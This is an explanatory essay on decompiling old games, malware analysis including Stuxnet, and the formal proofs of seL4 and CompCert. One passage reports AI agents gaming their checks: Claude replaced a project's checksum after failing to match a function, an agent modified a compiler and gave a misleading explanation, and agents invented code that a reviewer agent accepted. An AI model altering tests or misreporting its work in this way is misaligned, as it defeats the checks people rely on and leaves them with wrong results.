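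Playing an old game on a new machine doesn't require readable code. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled*, Lewis describes a tool that mechanically turns each instruction into a line of C. For example, an instruction that adds 32 to a register becomes a line that adds 32 to a variable standing for that register. Work on the recompiled version began when the game's decompilation was only about 75% complete.

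### Why it worked for games

The method suits old console games partly because volunteers can usually find out which compiler produced them. Malware writers don't publish their compiler settings, so Echo has to infer those as well as the code. Bi and colleagues tested Echo on the malware Mirai, where it matched 2.75 times as many functions as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It matched the functions one by one and did not rebuild the whole program, which malware analysts rarely need.

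The games are also small and don't change, so the GoldenEye volunteers could work towards the same bytes for almost ten years. Linux is far larger and changes daily. If a team took ten years to match one version, hardly anyone would still be using it when they finished.

The automatic pass-or-fail test may matter most, especially for work with AI. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that began without one. Three AI agents decompiled the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 while a fourth reviewed their work. Within a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and it started and loaded its maps. The code was very easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had misjudged types, invented some logic and left out other parts. The reviewer had accepted changes because the other agents had justified them in comments. Heumann's team then added an automatic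 check of each function against the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the reconstructed functions now match byte for byte.

Even an automatic test needs protection from the agents it checks. One agent working on Klonoa got stuck and modified the compiler. It explained that such an early game might have used an unknown older version, and the programmer believed this until more experienced volunteers dismissed it. In the Snowboard Kids 2 project, Claude failed to match a function and replaced the checksum, a short code used to confirm that the project's copy of the game is identical to the original. Lewis had to throw away all the work that followed, and he now blocks agents from editing the checksum.

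## How much of a hostile program must a malware analyst understand?

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers run it. Malware analysts rarely try to reconstruct a whole program. They start by asking what the program does, whom it targets, and how other people can detect and stop it. Some questions require reading very little of the program. If malware has encrypted a hospital's files, for example, the hospital wants to know whether the encryption has a flaw that would let it recover them, and an analyst may be able to answer that from the encryption routine alone.

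### From a suspicious file to a signature

Malware analysis starts with triage, in which an analyst quickly sorts files into familiar malware, probably harmless programs, and files that need a closer look. The analyst compares each file with known samples, then lists the readable text inside it and the operating-system functions it calls. A program labeled as a calculator needs a closer look if it records keystrokes and contacts a remote server.

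The analyst may then run the program in a sandbox, an isolated and usually simulated computer that records which files the program changes and which servers it tries to reach. This takes minutes and requires no reading of code, but it reveals only what the program does during that run. Some malware stays idle until a certain date, or until it reaches the machine its author targeted.

Many authors also pack their malware, which means storing the code in a compressed or encrypted form that a short routine restores when the program starts. Until then, an analyst who opens the file sees mostly gibberish. But a processor can't run the code in that form, so the analyst can let the program restore it and then copy it from memory. Other defences include adding pointless code, disguising calls to the operating system, and checking for a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory.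 Defences like these usually slow analysts down rather than stop them. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) describes an analyst who got past a debugger check by altering the program so that the check never found one.

When the code is readable, the analyst studies the parts that bear on the question, often in a decompiler, and then writes a signature, which is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that security software can search for on other computers. A signature that is too specific misses the next version of the malware, and one that is too general flags harmless programs. The analyst doesn't have to know what the bytes do, as long as harmless programs don't contain them.

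### What reverse engineers read and what they skip

Votipka and colleagues asked 16 reverse engineers, all with at least three years' experience, to repeat a recent analysis while sharing their screens. Eleven mainly hunted for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. All 16 worked in much the same way, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

They began with an overview of the program. Fifteen of them listed the text it contained and its calls to the operating system, and seven ran it to see what it did. Programmers who fix bugs in their own company's code can often skip this phase, because they can learn where to look from a bug report or a colleague.

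Next they scanned the most promising parts for beacons, the familiar signs that Ruven Brooks described in 1983. One analyst noticed the addresses of several well-known websites, followed by an attempt to connect to each. He concluded that the malware was checking whether the computer was online, because he had seen other malware do the same.

Finally, they tested specific guesses, 13 of the 16 by running the code under conditions they had chosen. One man suspected that a piece of malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method. He ran the malware and an open-source version of Blowfish on the same file of zeros, so that any difference in the output would show that the malware's version had been modified. After such tests, people went back to scanning with better guesses about where to look.

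Votipka and colleagues saw no participant read more than 50 lines of code line by line. Participants used rules of thumb to skip the rest. One ignored any function called from a hundred places, assuming it was probably an error check added by the compiler. Another started with the largest functions when she had no better lead. Such rules save a lot of time, but a malware author who knew them could hide code where analysts tend not to look.

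Participants in the study may have left out many of their dead ends, because the sessions averaged 70 minutes and the original analyses had taken between several hours and several weeks. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone's conclusions were correct.

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, reports a similar account from Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. Yona considers it a massive waste of time to reverse engineer a program completely. Beginners follow every value from place to place, while experts assume there is a shortcut, guess how a programmer would have written the part they care about, and look for evidence. For example, decompressing an image takes many multiplications of fractional numbers, which are rare in most other code.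 If the code that opens images calls a block full of them, that block is very likely the decompressor, and the expert can move on without reading it.

Nanda had thought the goal was to turn everything back into source code, and was surprised to hear that it rarely is. These are one expert's views, but they fit what Votipka and colleagues observed. Programmers who have the source code also read it selectively.

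### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The security company VirusBlokAda reported it on 17 June 2010. Another, Symantec, began investigating on 13 July, according to its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010). Symantec's software could detect the worm by name that same day, four months before its analysts knew what Stuxnet was designed to attack.

The component files in the worm's March 2010 version total about 690 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Even so, Symantec needed about three months and the work of "numerous individuals" to produce its first full report, published on 30 September. The company estimated that five to ten main developers might have taken six months to write the worm.

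The analysts worked out the Windows part first. Stuxnet spread through USB drives and office networks, using four vulnerabilities that Microsoft had not yet fixed. In early August Symantec reported that it also altered the code on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, and hid the changes from the engineers. Anyone who examined an infected controller from a clean computer could recognize the infection by a few instructions at the start of its main program. But nobody at Symantec could yet say what kind of plant the worm targeted.

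One clue was a pair of numbers that Stuxnet searched for in a controller's configuration. It attacked only if it found at least 33 occurrences in total, but the code contained no explanation of what the numbers were. Symantec asked the public for help, and a Dutch expert in Profibus, a network that connects controllers to machines, replied. Symantec used the expert's tips to identify the numbers, and announced in November that they were the Profibus identification codes of frequency converters from one company in Finland and one in Tehran. Frequency converters set the speed of a motor, and Stuxnet attacked only if they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The United States restricts exports of efficient converters that exceed 600 hertz, because they can be used to enrich uranium.

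The analysts could now describe the attack. Stuxnet monitored the converters for about 13 days, sped the motors up briefly, waited about 27 days and then slowed them almost to a stop. Meanwhile, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Running it in a sandbox for a few minutes, with no converters attached, would not have revealed any of this behavior.

Symantec was wrong when it declared that "we now understand the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code", because the worm contained a second attack, aimed at a larger controller. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, points out that he had shown in November 2010 how this code fed the controller pre-recorded readings, and that Symantec confirmed this in February 2011 without crediting him (Langner, 2011). By then Symantec could say that the code expected six groups of 164 devices and would interfere with 110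 in each, but it described the code's purpose as unknown. The block of data that held the commands was missing, and so was part of the function that should have created it, so even a perfect reading of this version could not have recovered the commands.

The missing function was in an older version of Stuxnet, which someone had submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. No antivirus company understood that version at the time. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues published Symantec's analysis, *Stuxnet 0.5*, more than five years later, in 2013. The function read the labels that a plant's engineers had given to their valves and sensors and used them to choose the attack's targets. The attack closed valves so that uranium gas would build up to about five times its normal pressure. The labels and the arrangement of the devices matched Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. McDonald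 and colleagues thank the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks nuclear programmes, for helping them understand centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the gas.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) estimates that this forgotten attack was about ten times as complex as the one on motor speeds. He argues that nobody could understand it from the code alone. Iran's centrifuges broke down so often that the plant had a protection system, which shut valves around failing machines and released the excess gas. Stuxnet took over that system. An analyst who didn't know why the valves were there could describe each command in the attack without understanding its purpose.

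McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the older version had damaged anything, and they write that other versions exist that nobody has recovered.

In a similar case, the security company SentinelOne in April 2026 described fast16, malware from 2005 that secretly falsified the results of high-precision calculation software (The Hacker News, 2026). In May, analysts at Symantec and Carbon Black identified its purpose, according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). The malware acted only when a simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Most programmers would not know that uranium reaches such a density only under the shock compression of an implosion bomb. Zetter explains in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the malware then gave the engineers false readings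 suggesting that the pressure in the core was too low.

### Automated verdicts

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype that uses language models to carry out most of this workflow without human help. Conventional tools identify the file type and map the program's control flow. A language model then examines functions one at a time, using decompilers and other tools, and logs the evidence for each finding. A separate tool checks the final report against that log. In one report, the model mistook a function for a defence against debuggers, and the checking tool marked the claim as unsupported.

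Microsoft acknowledges that malware classification, unlike matching decompilation, has no automatic test of success. Expert reviewers have to decide whether a verdict is right, and much of the evidence is ambiguous. For example, legitimate companies also protect their programs against reverse engineering.

Microsoft tested the system on two sets of files. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags.

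| Files tested | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly available Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard cases | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The hard cases were files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for review by human experts. When Project Ire labeled one of them malicious, it was right about nine times in ten. Its "harmless" labels were of little use, because the percentages imply that about half of the files it labeled harmless were malicious, compared with slightly more than half of all the hard cases. Over all the hard cases, its labels were right about 57% of the time, while labeling every file malicious would have been right about 55% of the time.

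Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security (*Project Ire*) that the system had several times contradicted a human expert and been right. A few successes are encouraging, but they don't show how often the system is right when it disagrees with an expert. Language models have improved a lot since these tests, so a current system would probably miss fewer files.

Human analysts also find it much easier to show that a file is malicious than to show that it is safe. A single function that disables antivirus software may justify blocking a file, but to show that the file is safe, an analyst would have to read even the parts that analysts learn from experience to skip. Even after months of work by a skilled team, Symantec wrongly announced that it understood all of Stuxnet.

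Malware sometimes runs code that is not in the file being analyzed. Stuxnet could download new code from its creators' servers and run it, so an analyst who understood every byte of the worm could not have listed everything it might do. For this reason, organizations often erase an infected computer and reinstall its software from a clean copy, instead of removing only the malware that analysts have identified. They need to understand much less about a program they are going to delete than about one they have to keep using.

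## What did it take to prove a kernel and a compiler correct?

An organization that erases an infected computer still has to reinstall an operating system and other programs. All of them depend on the kernel and on the compiler that built them. A bug in either can undermine a program that has no bugs of its own.

On 29 July 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof of functional correctness for the seL4 microkernel. In the same decade, Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France proved that CompCert, a C compiler, preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Both teams used proof assistants, software that checks every step of a formal proof. The seL4 team used Isabelle, and Leroy's team used Rocq, then called Coq.

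### How the seL4 proof works

seL4 does very little. It shares out processor time and memory, passes messages between programs, and stops each program from touching anything it has no permission to use. File systems and device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Heiser and colleagues described this small kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification sets out what the kernel does, the executable specification sets out how, and the C code is what the compiler translates.

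The levels differ clearly in how they choose which thread to run next. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the processor can run in turn with others. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any thread that is ready, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification, which the team derived from a prototype written in Haskell, keeps ready threads in queues and picks one with the highest priority. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

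A lower level refines a higher one if the higher level allows everything the lower one can do. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification.

To prove each of these steps, the team defined a relation R between states of the two levels. R(s, σ) means that the lower level's state s represents the upper level's state σ. They then proved the following for every operation of the kernel:

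```
if    R(s, σ) holds and the lower level can go from s to s′,
then  the upper level can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.
```

If the two levels start in related states, they are still related after any number of operations, so every run of the lower level has a matching run of the upper one. States related by R are equal in everything visible from outside the kernel, so no program can observe behaviour that the specification forbids.

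Suppose the lower level takes thread A from the front of a queue. The upper level may choose any ready thread, so the two levels match only if A is ready. The kernel records with each thread whether it is ready, and the queue duplicates that information for speed. The team therefore had to prove that the queues and the records agree before and after every operation. Such a property is called an invariant, and the sorting routine proof described earlier also relied on one.

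Invariants took 80% of the work of connecting the abstract and executable specifications, because a pointer operation anywhere in the kernel might break one. Some were subtle, such as those involved in reusing memory. Before the kernel reuses memory, it must check that nothing else still refers to it. Searching all of memory would be far too slow, so the kernel compares two pointers instead. It took a group of invariants to show that this local test always gives the right answer for the entire system.

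The proof makes almost no assumptions about the programs that run on seL4. In the model, a program may make any change to any memory it can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

Refinement lets a lower level do less than the level above allows. A kernel that only ever ran the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification's scheduling rule. The more detailed executable specification rules that out, so anyone who wants to know which thread will run next has to read that one.

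### From C code to the binary

The 2009 theorem covered the kernel's C code but not the compiled binary. Its users had to trust GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, to work correctly and to interpret C in the way the proof assumed. A mismatch was a real concern because the C standard is ambiguous in places.

Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, closed most of this gap without verifying GCC. Their tools compare the binary with the C code, function by function, and prove automatically that the binary refines the C. This method, translation validation, shows that the compiler made no mistake in one particular compilation, so engineers have to repeat the check whenever they recompile the kernel. Sewell and colleagues checked all the functions in the original proof, from a kernel of 9,500 lines of C, but left out the routines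 written directly in assembly. The method worked at GCC's first level of optimization and, for most of the kernel, at its second.

Researchers have also proved that the specification itself enforces security. Under it, no program can change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without permission. Each proof applies to particular processors and settings, and porting one can take years. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026.

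### What the seL4 proof cost

Published figures for seL4 differ because they measure different things. The clearest sets are in Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* and in *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel.

| Count | Figure | From |
|---|---|---|
| C code in the kernel, 2009 | 8,700 lines | Trustworthy Systems |
| C code that the proof covered, 2009 | 7,500 lines | Trustworthy Systems |
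| Assembly code, 2009 | 600 lines | Trustworthy Systems |
| Proof, 2009 | 200,000 lines | Trustworthy Systems |
| All proofs, 2026 | well over 1 million lines | Heiser |
| Work on the correctness proof itself | 11 person-years | Heiser |
| The same, plus reusable tools and libraries | about 20 person-years | Heiser |
| Whole project, including models the team later dropped | about 25 person-years | Klein |

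In 2009 the team had about 27 lines of proof for every line of C that the proof covered. Today's million lines also include the security proofs, new features and versions for other processors, so the original theorem took fewer.

Klein puts the cost at about $700 per line of code for the whole project, and less than $350 per line for the kernel's own proof. An industry estimate for certifying software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, was $1,000 per line. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since certification is mostly about security and involves more than checking code. The industry estimate is also a rule of thumb, so it is weak evidence that the proof saved money. The figures do show that the proof was affordable for a small kernel that many products could share.

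Connecting the two specifications led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to correct design faults, such as a missing check on a program's request. The team then found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects before the C proof began in earnest, and 144 through the proof itself. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. But the code was new, and a vendor would have tested it for longer before selling it.

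Updating the proof after a change to verified code can take much more work than the change itself. In one day, the team designed and implemented a system call (a request that a program makes to the kernel) that combined several existing ones, and they adjusted the proof in less than a week. Adding a faster way for programs to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year of proof work, because it broke invariants on which much of the kernel relied. The largest feature added since 2009 supports systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, such as those in cars. Proofcraft finished the feature's functional correctness proof in June 2026, for RISC-V processors only.

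Proof effort grows with roughly the square of a specification's size, so verifying much larger kernels is a daunting task. AI has begun to change how much effort proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

### CompCert's theorem

Sewell and colleagues checked one compiled program, while Leroy proved that a compiler is correct for every program it compiles. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) calls this result semantic preservation.

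Let S be a source program and T the assembly code that CompCert produces from it. A behaviour B is what an observer could record during one run: the inputs and outputs in order, and whether the program finishes or runs forever. Writing T ⇓ B for "T can have behaviour B", the theorem is:

```
for all S and T:
    if Compile(S) = OK(T) and S is safe,
    then for every behaviour B:   T ⇓ B  implies  S ⇓ B
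```

In words, the compiled program does only what the source program could have done. This is refinement again, with the source program as the specification. The implication holds in only one direction because C sometimes lets the compiler choose, for example, which of two function calls in an expression to make first.

The theorem applies only when two conditions hold. The first, `Compile(S) = OK(T)`, means that the compiler accepted the program, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem. Only use and testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile. The second, that the source program is "safe", means that it never does anything C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. If someone calls the score-sorting routine with a count of 1,000 for a list of ten, the source program isn't safe and the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled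 program.

### A chain of small translations

Leroy divided CompCert into passes that each make one limited change to the program, because proving the whole compiler correct in one step would be too difficult. The 2009 version had 14 passes and used eight intermediate languages between a simplified form of C and assembly.

In the sorting routine's line `score[j] = score[j-1]`, for example, CompCert's early passes replace the list notation with explicit addresses, so that `score[j-1]` becomes the four bytes that begin 4 × (j − 1) bytes after the start of the list. Other passes choose processor instructions for that arithmetic and arrange the whole function as a graph of simple steps. At this stage each value has its own temporary variable, and there can be any number of them. CompCert optimizes the graph, for example by calculating a repeated expression only once. It then assigns the temporary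 variables to the processor's few registers, puts the instructions into a single sequence, and lays out the memory the function needs while it runs.

Each pass has its own proof of correctness, and the proofs link together as those for seL4 do, but most of Leroy's proofs go in the opposite direction. The seL4 team showed that the upper level could match each step of the lower one. Leroy showed that the translated program could match each step of the original, which is usually easier because one step of C becomes several instructions. Matching the original is enough to rule out any other behaviour because assembly code is deterministic, meaning that with the same inputs it can behave in only one way.

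Leroy left some of CompCert's algorithms unverified. Good methods for assigning variables to registers are complicated, so CompCert uses unverified code to find an assignment, then a small verified checker to confirm that no two values needed at the same time share a register. If the checker rejects the assignment, compilation stops, so a bug in the unverified code can prevent a program from compiling but can't cause it to be compiled incorrectly.

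By 2009 CompCert's development had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About three quarters of those lines were proof, and the rest defined the languages and the compiler. Later versions brought the totals to roughly 100,000 lines and six person-years. These figures are much smaller than seL4's, but a line of Rocq is not equivalent to a line of Isabelle, and seL4's totals include tools that the team had to build first. The programs CompCert compiled were also fast enough to use, running about 12% slower in Leroy's tests on a PowerPC processor than those compiled by GCC at its second optimization level.

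### Six years of random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah report an unusually severe test of CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid everything C leaves undefined, so a program should produce the same output whichever correct compiler is used. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the binaries and compared the output. If one binary's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault.

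Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers. Every compiler they tested crashed at some point on a valid program and, worse, silently translated one into code that did the wrong thing. Even CompCert produced wrong code, because of errors in its front end, which reads and simplifies the source code and had no proof at the time.

Another problem came from the processor model that the proof relied on. Leroy's formal model of the PowerPC omitted the limit on the size of a number in an instruction. When a function needed a lot of memory, CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large to fit. The assembler, which turns assembly into a binary, rejected the code. Without that check, the real program would have failed even though the theorem was true of the model.

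The researchers found wrong-code bugs in all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's middle passes, where it optimizes programs. In a passage quoted in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, they call the development version of early 2011 "the only compiler we have tested for which Csmith cannot find wrong-code errors". They had spent about six CPU-years looking for these errors, equivalent to one processor running for six years. CompCert has fewer chances to go wrong because it optimizes less aggressively than GCC, but that hardly explains a complete absence of such bugs.

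CompCert's developers later verified its parser, the part of the front end that works out the source code's grammatical structure. The theorem still doesn't cover the tools that prepare the source file, or the assembler and linker that build the final binary.

### What seL4 still takes on trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but is not proved. CompCert's includes the assembler and the description of the processor. The seL4 developers publish a list of their assumptions, and experience since 2009 has informally tested how much those assumptions matter.

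According to the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the proof was finished. The verified versions of the kernel also contain some unverified code, and developers found small defects in every class of it during the same period. They found more in versions without a proof.

This record is impressive, but the people who keep the count also develop the kernel. A "functional defect" is a departure from the specification, which the theorem rules out. A long period without one is therefore evidence that the proof checker and the model of C are sound, but it does not guarantee that a verified kernel will never crash.

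The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug in how the kernel handled the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. A program could crash the kernel by requesting cleanup of the cached copy of memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel didn't check before trying to access that memory. Every previous version for many 32-bit Arm processors had this flaw, including the verified ones, because the proof assumed that the kernel used its cache instructions correctly. A program needed considerable authority to trigger the crash, but the Foundation rated the bug critical.

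Assembly code is a related weak point because the proof assumes it is correct. The kernel needs it for tasks that C can't express, such as saving one thread's registers and loading another's. The Foundation says there are about 340 lines of it on Arm. The same July 2026 release fixed a thread-switching bug that let one thread overwrite a register value belonging to another. This bug, too, affected verified versions, and the proof could not have exposed it because the model does not include that register.

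The proof also covers the kernel only after it has booted. About 1,200 lines of boot code must load the kernel into memory and put it into a correct initial state, and developers have found small defects in that code. They once proved the design of an earlier version correct, so the boot code could be verified with enough money and effort.

Hardware is harder to deal with. A processor fault, overheating or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can make a correct program malfunction. An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately, for instance by reading the same rows of memory so often that neighbouring bits change. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that these devices work correctly, so their drivers have to be verified too, unless separate hardware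 restricts which memory the devices can access.

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing, a gap its developers knew about from the start. Programs that share a processor also share its cache, so one program can sometimes infer what another has been doing from how long its own memory accesses take. The proof rules out leaks through the kernel's memory but not through these timing channels, because its formal model of the processor leaves out time. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, presents continuing work on "time protection", which is meant to close them.

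The proof also holds only if the kernel runs on a single core, one of the several processors on a modern chip. *seL4® Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Corey Lewis, 2024) explains that the existing proof treats each kernel operation as if it happened all at once. With two cores, a program on one can change memory halfway through an operation on the other, and that can happen at almost any point in more than 500 functions. Proofcraft plans to run a separate copy of seL4, with its own memory, on each core so that most of the old proof still applies. That work was still under way in April 2026.

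Many customers can't wait for a proof and use unverified multicore versions. In 2024 the developers fixed a bug that let a program crash one of these versions, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024). Support for running other operating systems inside seL4 on Intel-type processors has no proof either, and the July 2026 release removed a flaw in it that could have let an attacker run any code with the kernel's full privileges. The same programmers work on the verified and unverified versions, and by the Foundation's account even the unverified ones have fewer defects than ordinary software. The difference in defects between the two is therefore fairly good evidence for the value of the proof, rather than of careful programmers.

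AI has made it easier to search the code that the proofs don't cover. For seL4 version 17.0.0, the developers audited this code even in the verified versions, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the problems the developers fixed.

### Bugs in other verified systems

seL4 and CompCert might be exceptional, since their developers spent years on them. Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues looked at three less mature systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with each other even when messages go missing or machines fail. All three, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, were research prototypes with proofs that their implementations were correct.

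Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code, tested it and found 16 bugs. None was in the distributed protocols that the teams had verified, even though such protocols are easy to get wrong. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, this layer encoded requests in a way that let a client insert extra commands. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

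The bugs in the tools are the most worrying, because one of them could make the checker accept an incorrect program. This is a good reason to use proof assistants like Isabelle, in which a small core checks every step and a separate program can check the result again. The other bugs were easier to guard against. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three prototypes, so it can't establish how common such bugs are, but they were in much the same places as those in seL4 and CompCert.

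### Can a proof apply to a machine?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that verification could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. Mathematical proof applies to abstract objects, such as algorithms, but a running program is a physical process. People can learn what a physical process will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. A proof about a program is therefore a proof about a model of that process.

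Ten computer scientists responded with a furious letter accusing Fetzer of attacking a parody of their work. They objected that nobody serious believed a proof could rule out a broken wire. But Fetzer was right that a proof about a program cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do. The seL4 Foundation accepts that engineers will always have to check some assumptions about the physical world by other means. The missing limit in CompCert's description of the PowerPC and the cache bug in seL4 are both cases where a theorem was true of the model but the machine behaved differently.

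The better reply is that a proof changes what people have to check by experience. Heiser and colleagues write that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves the specification and a list of assumptions to check. Klein adds that the model of C is the same for every program, so engineers who have tested it thoroughly once can rely on it again. Fetzer's argument would apply equally to a bridge. Engineers can't prove that the steel is sound, but they still calculate the loads on a model of the bridge, and they also test the steel.

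The seL4 developers also test their kernel, running hundreds of tests on every change. Many of these tests cover versions that have no proof, or the cache and other hardware that the proof assumes to work correctly. The developers test the verified code too, to check whether the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

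## Must a program be designed for proof before it can be proved?

For decades the standard advice was too pessimistic in saying that a program had to be designed for proof from the start, but some of the reasoning behind it still holds. The teams that proved seL4 and CompCert correct had also written the programs, so they could change anything that made a proof too difficult. Most engineers who want a guarantee about a program are working with code that somebody else wrote, usually without considering proof. In the autumn of 2026, AI agents wrote proofs about more than a hundred widely used libraries that had not been designed for proof.

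### Hiding decisions inside modules

A module is a part of a program that a programmer can write and change separately from the rest. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas asked how to divide a program into modules. His example was a program that prints a keyword index. It takes each title in a list, makes every version possible by moving words from the front to the end, and prints them all in alphabetical order. "Decline and Fall" also appears as "and Fall Decline" and "Fall Decline and", so a reader who remembers only "Fall" can find it.

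The obvious design has one module for each step: reading the titles, shifting the words, sorting and printing. These modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, so the programmers who write them must know exactly how the tables store each character. If they pack the characters differently, they have to change every module.

Parnas preferred to assign each decision that might change to a single module and hide it from the others, which he called information hiding. A storage module holds the titles, and the rest of the program calls it to get, for example, the third character of the second word in the fifth title. When the way the titles are packed changes, the programmers rewrite only the storage module.

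David Parnas proposed information hiding mainly to make programs easier to change and understand, but it also makes them easier to prove. Suppose a proof depends on a table staying in a certain order. If any part of the program can write to the table, someone has to show that every part preserves the order. If only one module can write to it, they need to check only that module.

### Preconditions and postconditions

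To prove a module correct on its own, an engineer needs a precise statement of what it requires from the rest of the program and what it delivers. Tony Hoare provided a notation for this in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In its modern form, `{P} C {Q}` means that if the precondition P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards.

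Hoare also gave rules for each kind of instruction. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition. Suppose x must be at most 10 after the instruction `x = x + 1`. Replacing x in that postcondition with x + 1 gives x + 1 ≤ 10, so x must be at most 9 beforehand.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe a function that reads data in chunks, and part of it makes a good exercise. The data is `cap` bytes long, the caller has already read `pos` of them, and `len` is the number the caller wants next. The function must reduce `len` if too few bytes remain. A correct version, with its conditions, is:

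```
{ pos ≤ cap }
if (len > cap - pos)
    len = cap - pos;
{ pos + len ≤ cap }
```

The postcondition means that the function won't read past the end of the data. If the caller asks for too much, the program sets `len` to `cap - pos`. Substituting this into the postcondition gives pos + (cap − pos) ≤ cap, which simplifies to cap ≤ cap and is always true. Otherwise, len ≤ cap − pos already, and adding pos to both sides gives the postcondition. The proof needs the precondition because C stores these sizes as numbers that can't be negative. If `pos` were larger than `cap`, the subtraction would wrap round to a very large number and the test would let almost any request through.

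The function that Lim and colleagues print has a bug in these lines:

```
if (len > cap)
    len = cap;
```

The same substitution now gives `pos + cap ≤ cap`, which is true only when `pos` is 0, so the function is safe on the first read but not on later ones. A caller who reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data gets 16 bytes from beyond the end.

Anyone who calls the correct version can rely on its two conditions without reading the code between them, and its author can rewrite that code as long as the conditions still hold. Hoare's rules therefore let engineers prove a program one module at a time. They don't show that the code finishes, which needs a separate argument.

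### How the seL4 team changed its kernel

Klein and colleagues described in 2009 how the proof had shaped the design of the seL4 kernel. In most kernels, a device such as a keyboard can interrupt the processor at almost any moment, and the kernel may then start a second task before finishing the first. A proof has to cover every point where this could happen. seL4 runs with interrupts switched off and checks for them at a few chosen points during long operations, so the team could treat the code between those points as uninterrupted.

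The team also moved decisions about memory out of the kernel. Heiser explains that seL4 hands all free memory to the first program that runs. When the kernel later needs memory, for example to create a thread, a program has to supply it. The team therefore had to prove that the kernel hands memory over safely, but not that programs divide it sensibly.

The programmers gave up some features of C as well. For example, they never took the address of a local variable. If they had, any write through a pointer could have changed that variable, and the proof would have had to rule this out for each write. These restrictions did not make the kernel slow, and Heiser describes seL4 as the benchmark for microkernel performance.

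### What size costs

The size of what is being proved affects a proof even more than style does. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other Isabelle projects. They compared the size of each lemma's statement, including the definitions it relies on, with the length of its proof. Proof length grew with roughly the square of the statement's size, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. Earlier work had found that effort grows in proportion to proof length.

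Heiser applies this quadratic relationship to modules. If a specification has 1,000 lines, the proof takes 1,000², or 1,000,000, units of effort. Proving ten modules with 100-line specifications takes 10 × 100², or 100,000, units, a tenth as much. In general, splitting a specification of size n into k equal parts reduces the effort from n² to k × (n/k)², or n²/k.

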